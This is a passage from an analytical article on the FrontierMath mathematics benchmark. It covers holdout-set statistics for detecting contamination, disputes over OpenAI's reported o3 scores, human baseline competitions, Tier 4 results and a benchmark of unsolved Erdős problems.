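or 6.7 percentage points. By the usual convention, a gap counts as statistically significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. That requires about 1.96 standard errors, or 13 points.

For example, if a model solved 68 of the 250 accessible problems (27%) and 7 of the 50 held-out ones (14%), the gap would be just large enough for Epoch to rule out chance. If it solved 67 and 8, the overall score would be the same, but the gap would be 11 points, which is too small to do so. Yet if contamination caused that gap, it would have inflated the model's score on the accessible problems by about two-thirds.

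Even a true advantage of 13 points would show up as significant only about half the time, because luck can shrink the measured gap as well as widen it. The advantage would have to be about 19 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. A result of "no significant difference" on a holdout set of this size therefore rules out a model having memorised most of the answers, but not its having gained 5 or 10 points from seeing some of them.

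The test is least sensitive when a model solves about half the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. Epoch noted that this difference was not statistically significant. At those solve rates, the gap would have had to be about 15 points to be significant.

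Glazer said on Reddit that Epoch was picking the 50 problems at random from a larger set it was about to add to the benchmark, and was producing that set in the same way as before. Random selection stops anyone from making the holdout set unusually easy or hard, but it only guarantees a fair comparison with the rest of the new batch. If that batch contained about 120 problems (the difference between the 180 in the November version and the final 300), the comparison would be between 50 problems and 70, and the gap would have to be about 16 points. Comparing the 50 with all the others is more sensitive, but assumes that the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Epoch can check this by testing models from other companies, which have had access to neither set. If those models also score lower on the held-out problems, contamination is not the reason.

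Withholding the answers doesn't help if OpenAI works them out itself. Romer objected that a company with the problem statements could pay mathematicians to solve them, and compared OpenAI to a rich pupil who gets the exam questions in advance and hires help. OpenAI would also know which 50 problems to work on, since those would be the ones without solutions. At a few hours or days of a specialist's time per problem, the cost would be small for a company of its size. But this would be deliberate fraud, and it would involve outsiders who might talk. Withholding only the solutions is a reasonable safeguard against carelessness and against a company that trains on whatever answers it has, but a poor one against a company determined to cheat.

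### What Epoch disclosed afterwards

Epoch AI promised in January 2025 that future contributors would learn about industry funding and data access before they took part, and said it was contacting existing contributors individually. By then OpenAI had commissioned a harder set of problems, which became Tier 4.

Epoch AI kept the promise for the Berkeley meeting by stating on the event's website that OpenAI was funding FrontierMath and had access to the problems for evaluations, apart from a held-out set. Mathematicians could read this before applying, but the notice did not mention who would own their work.

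Epoch also improved the holdout set. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, OpenAI has the statements and solutions of 30 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch withholds both for the other 20. This answers Romer's objection for those 20, because nobody can hire mathematicians to solve questions they have not seen. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has all 300 statements and 247 of the solutions. Epoch withheld the other 53 solutions, slightly more than it had planned. Tier 4 has a larger share of held-out problems, 40% against 18%, but because there are only 20, the gap between a model's scores on them and on the rest must be even wider to be distinguishable from chance.

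Besiroglu and colleagues' launch announcement now ends with a conflict of interest statement that explains who owns the benchmark and who can access it, though a placeholder stands where the date of the final version should be. Epoch's results pages, including those for v2, state that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch sometimes reports an OpenAI model's scores separately for the problems OpenAI can access and the held-out problems, as in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, so that readers can compare them.

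Epoch AI still works for the companies whose models it tests. It lists two further projects for OpenAI in 2026, including a "FrontierMath Data Audit", and evaluation work for Google DeepMind and xAI. It has committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

Epoch AI has also changed who owns the problems. Its *About FrontierMath* describes the newer collection of unsolved problems as Epoch's sole property. Any company can buy access to the programs that check solutions. When Epoch launched the collection in July 2026, only OpenAI had bought access.

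## What the scores showed, from o3 to Tier 4

### The 25% score and Glazer's reaction

When OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, no other model had scored above 2% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's chart gave two results for o3, one of 10% or less and one of about 25%. o3 used more computing power to get the higher score. According to *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, it probably made six attempts at each problem for the lower score and 1,000 for the higher one.

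Matolcsi asked Glazer about the result the next day. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Matolcsi recalls that Glazer was shocked too, and expected o3 to "crush the IMO" and easily win a gold medal.

Glazer's thread on the difficulty ratings gave some reason for caution. Of the problems Epoch had seen models solve, about 40% were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. Suppose that a model scores 25% on a set of 100 problems, with 25 in Tier 1, 50 in Tier 2 and 25 in Tier 3. If its correct answers followed Glazer's mix, its solve rates would be:

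- Tier 1: 10 of 25, or 40%
- Tier 2: 12.5 of 50, or 25%
- Tier 3: 2.5 of 25, or 10%

This is an illustration, not o3's reported result, since Glazer's percentages covered all the models Epoch had seen. A model with this profile would fail on 60% of the olympiad and undergraduate problems, which is a weak basis for expecting an easy gold medal. If most of its Tier 3 solutions were shortcuts, as Glazer thought was typical, it would have properly solved fewer than 5% of the Tier 3 problems.

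### Why OpenAI's scores were higher than Epoch's

The gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's results first became clear with o3-mini, a smaller, publicly available model. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting and with Python, solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt. Epoch measured 11%. A FrontierMath contributor called this threefold difference "Not Great" in a comment on Matolcsi's essay.

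Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools, prompts and limits) or more computing time. OpenAI also used an older version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch used one with 290.

The change of problems probably explains little. Tier 3 grew from about 25% of the benchmark to 40% between the two versions, while Tier 1 shrank from 25% to 20% and Tier 2 from 50% to 40%. With the solve rates in the example above, a model's score would fall only from 25% to 22%. The effect would be even smaller with OpenAI's figures for o3-mini, which put its Tier 3 score at more than 28%, close to its overall score. But in Epoch's tests at a medium setting, o3-mini had a much higher solve rate on Tier 1 than on the other two tiers.

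Computing time could matter much more. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run, 35% at least once in two runs, 43% in eight and 46% in 32, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). A system that ran the model 32 times and always identified the right answer would therefore gain 17 percentage points over a single run. Real systems can't always identify it. One common method is to submit the most frequent answer, which fails if the model usually makes the same mistake.

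The gap between the scores is some evidence that OpenAI's models had not memorised the answers. A score of 32% on 180 problems means about 58 correct answers. If o3-mini had memorised them, it should have been able to repeat them in Epoch's test without much computing time, which would have given it at least 20% on the 290 problems. It scored 11%, or about 32 correct answers. This argument assumes that most of the 180 problems remained in the larger set and that both tests used the same model, which may not be true.

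Epoch published its results for the released o3 and o4-mini on 18 April 2025. The released o3 scored about 10%, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* presented the shortfall as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely. But the released model was not the one from December. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes a statement from the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on reasoning puzzles before its release. The foundation said that the public version "is a different model" and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested.

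Epoch's test therefore neither confirmed nor disproved the 25% score. Glazer had said in January that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it evaluated the model, but Epoch later evaluated a different one. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that Epoch had been unable to reproduce the figure. By September 2025 the best score in Epoch's own tests was 24.83% (72 of 290 problems), roughly what OpenAI had announced for o3 nine months earlier, and it came from a newer model, GPT-5.

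### Results on the held-out problems

Tier 4 provides the clearest early comparison between problems OpenAI had and problems it had never seen. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems in each of two runs. It solved four problems in both runs, making eight different problems in all. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems but not to the other 20.

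Five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were among those withheld from OpenAI. It solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of those OpenAI had seen, the reverse of what memorisation would tend to produce. If the two groups were equally hard, however, chance alone would put at least five of the eight in the withheld group about 18% of the time. The result shows no advantage from access, but the sample is too small to detect a modest one.

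Scores from other companies are better evidence. In May 2026 Epoch tested a Google system that uses several AI agents to work on mathematics. It solved 23 of the 48 problems, including three that no earlier system had solved, and OpenAI's access to the benchmark cannot account for that score. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) explains that Epoch's staff typed in the problems themselves and that the developers could not see the problems or watch the system work.

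### Glazer's reply to Matolcsi

In a March 2025 essay, Matolcsi compared o3-mini's 32% with its work on ordinary competition problems. He tried it on problems from KöMaL, a Hungarian contest for school pupils, and judged it about as good as the country's best eighth-grader. One problem asks whether a grasshopper can visit every positive whole number exactly once while also making a jump of every positive whole-number length exactly once. o3-mini got the answer wrong every time he tried. Five pupils, including one eighth-grader, had solved the problem in the contest.

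OpenAI's similar scores for Tier 3 and the whole benchmark made him more doubtful. If a model does nearly as well on research-level problems as on olympiad-level ones, it is hard to say whether the model is more like a clever schoolchild or a researcher. Matolcsi guessed that it was like neither, and that a similar share of the problems in each group had turned out to need no new idea.

In his reply, Glazer gave up part of his earlier view. He could only guess that the higher o3 and o3-mini scores reflected "some combination of extreme compute, tool use, scaffolding, majority vote, etc." He was fairly sure that the public could not get such performance from the models, and certainly not performance capable of "crushing IMO problems".

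But Glazer also had evidence that Matolcsi lacked: the reasoning traces from o3-mini's high-scoring run, which he described as extremely long. He said the model did "a pretty good job" of catching its own errors and hallucinations in a kind of internal dialogue, then tried again until it found an approach it was confident in. Matolcsi had thought that extra time would not help much, because the models he used seemed to go round in circles. He added a note to his essay calling Glazer's observation an interesting update, though he still stood by many of his points.

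The traces suggest that more computing time could raise scores so much because it gives a model time to correct the mistakes it detects. The final solutions may still have been unsound, since a model can also rely on a pattern it has not proved. Glazer said he was still writing up his analysis and asking the problems' authors for their opinions, and that he would revise his IMO predictions based on what he learned.

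His alternative to secrecy, testing models on about 30 new problems a month and then publishing them, would produce less precise scores. At a solve rate of 25%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 30 problems and 2.5 points with 290. One month's problems might also be harder than the next month's, so Epoch would have to keep retesting older models to measure progress. At the rates Epoch advertised for FrontierMath, the problems themselves would cost only $9,000 to $30,000 a month.

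### The human competition

In his reply, Glazer also mentioned a competition at the end of the month that would show how well people do on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* invited mathematicians to sign up for the event, which Epoch held on 30 March 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. About 40 strong undergraduates and specialists took part, in eight teams of four or five. They had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. They could use the internet and write programs, but not consult AI or anyone outside their team.

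Seven of the problems were suitable for good undergraduates. The other 16 were Tier 3 problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, which Epoch chose to suit the specialists who had signed up. Epoch wanted the competition to test reasoning more than how many fields a team knew. It dropped an eighth undergraduate problem because the problem's author was competing.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives the results:

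| | Share of the 23 problems solved |
|---|---|
| Average team | 19% |
| o4-mini, medium setting, one attempt | 22% |
| All eight teams combined | 35% |

o4-mini solved only problems that at least one team also solved. It beat the average team by less than one problem, so the fairest reading is that they did about equally well.

Epoch then estimated how people would do on the full benchmark, which has a smaller share of Tier 3 problems. It calculated a solve rate for each tier and weighted the rates by the tiers' shares of the benchmark. This gave 30% for the average team and 52% for all the teams combined, so Epoch put the human baseline between 30% and 50%. However, the same method predicted that o4-mini would score 37% on the full benchmark, but it actually scored 19%. Epoch thought the easier problems in the competition might have been unusually easy for their tiers. If that inflated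 the human estimates by the same factor as o4-mini's, the corrected estimates would be about 15% and 27%.

The time limit, however, worked against the human teams. Each team of four or five had roughly 20 person-hours in total, or less than an hour per problem, and no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. The competition is therefore weak evidence of what experts could do with enough time, but it does show that by spring 2025 a small, publicly available model could match a capable team working for an afternoon.

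Epoch predicted that AI would clearly exceed its 30–50% range by the end of 2025. That was slightly too optimistic. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored 38% on Tiers 1–3, within the range.

### Olympiad gold

Glazer's prediction about the IMO proved closer to the truth than it had seemed in March 2025, but not for o3. In July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal. In a separate test, the released models o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 produced no completely correct solutions, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. That test did not include the powerful December version of o3 that had prompted Glazer's prediction.

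The gold-level results somewhat overstate the systems' ability. An IMO normally has two hard problems, but Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the 2025 contest had only one by Evan Chen's difficulty ratings. A system could therefore win gold without solving any hard problem. The mathematician Emily Riehl, who wrote the Scientific American article, also noted that AI models often generate many solutions and select the best, which no contestant may do.

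Still, the models wrote proofs, and a proof that relies on a guess or an unproved pattern gets few marks. Matolcsi had argued that FrontierMath scores are weak evidence of skill at writing proofs. The released o3's results support him, because it could solve some FrontierMath problems but no IMO problem. But the leading companies closed the gap between solving FrontierMath problems and writing proofs within months.

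### Tier 4 from 6% to 98%

Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025. The best model was o4-mini, at 6.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 scored zero (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). Scores at launch were low partly because Epoch had paid authors for problems that o4-mini could not solve. The model still solved three of the 48, which shows how much its performance varied between attempts.

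Scores then rose at an increasing pace:

| Date | System | Score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% | v1 |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10% | v1 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | v1 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | v1 |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | v1 |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable | 90% | v2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | v2 |

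Part of the rise from 48% in May 2026 to 98% in September comes from corrections to the benchmark, so the true improvement was smaller, perhaps much smaller. Epoch found errors in 19 of the 50 problems, so as few as 29 of the 48 private ones may have been sound when Epoch tested Google's system. If all 23 of that system's correct answers were on sound problems, it had already solved up to 79% of the sound ones.

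OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the final score and declared Tier 4 saturated. The score was 97.6% before rounding, or 40 of the 41 private problems in v2. Later in September, Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

Memorisation is a poor explanation for a score this high. Epoch removed only seven problems in 2026, so at least 13 of the 20 withheld from OpenAI remained, and a model with only one wrong answer solved at least 12 of them. This assumes that Epoch continued to withhold them after the corrections. Claude Fable's 90% is also evidence against memorisation, since Anthropic, which developed it, has no access to the private problems.

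### Problems nobody has solved

Yang-Hui He, one of the Tier 4 authors, concludes in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that AI can now solve "the generic research problem in any branch of mathematics" 90% of the time, provided the problem is well defined. This claim goes beyond what the scores show, because every Tier 4 problem had an answer that its author already knew.

Epoch AI had begun to test models on unsolved problems before Tier 4 was saturated, and announced its first collection in January 2026. In May, about 500 mathematicians and theoretical physicists met in five cities to write what Yang-Hui He calls an informal "Tier 5". They also rated how important a solution to each problem would be. By autumn, AI alone had solved five of the 49 problems, and people working with AI had solved another five. The ten solved problems included six of the 22 rated "moderately interesting", but only two of the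 nine in the two highest categories.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from his list of Erdős problems as some of the most significant and difficult. A model must submit a proof or disproof in the proof assistant Lean. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 of computing and 72 hours. In Epoch's first test, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

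Requiring Lean makes the test considerably harder. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page argument. When people translated it into Lean, it took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem the argument relied on. A model might therefore find a solution and still use up its budget before submitting a valid proof. Epoch made further attempts with larger budgets, spending over $220,000 in all, and Astra solved three more problems. Most of the other 63 remained unsolved after two to five attempts each.

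The Erdős benchmark also does not need the secrecy that Glazer had come to doubt. Anyone can read the problems, and a model cannot have learned a solution that did not exist when its training ended. Once a solution appears, Epoch can exclude that problem when it tests later models.
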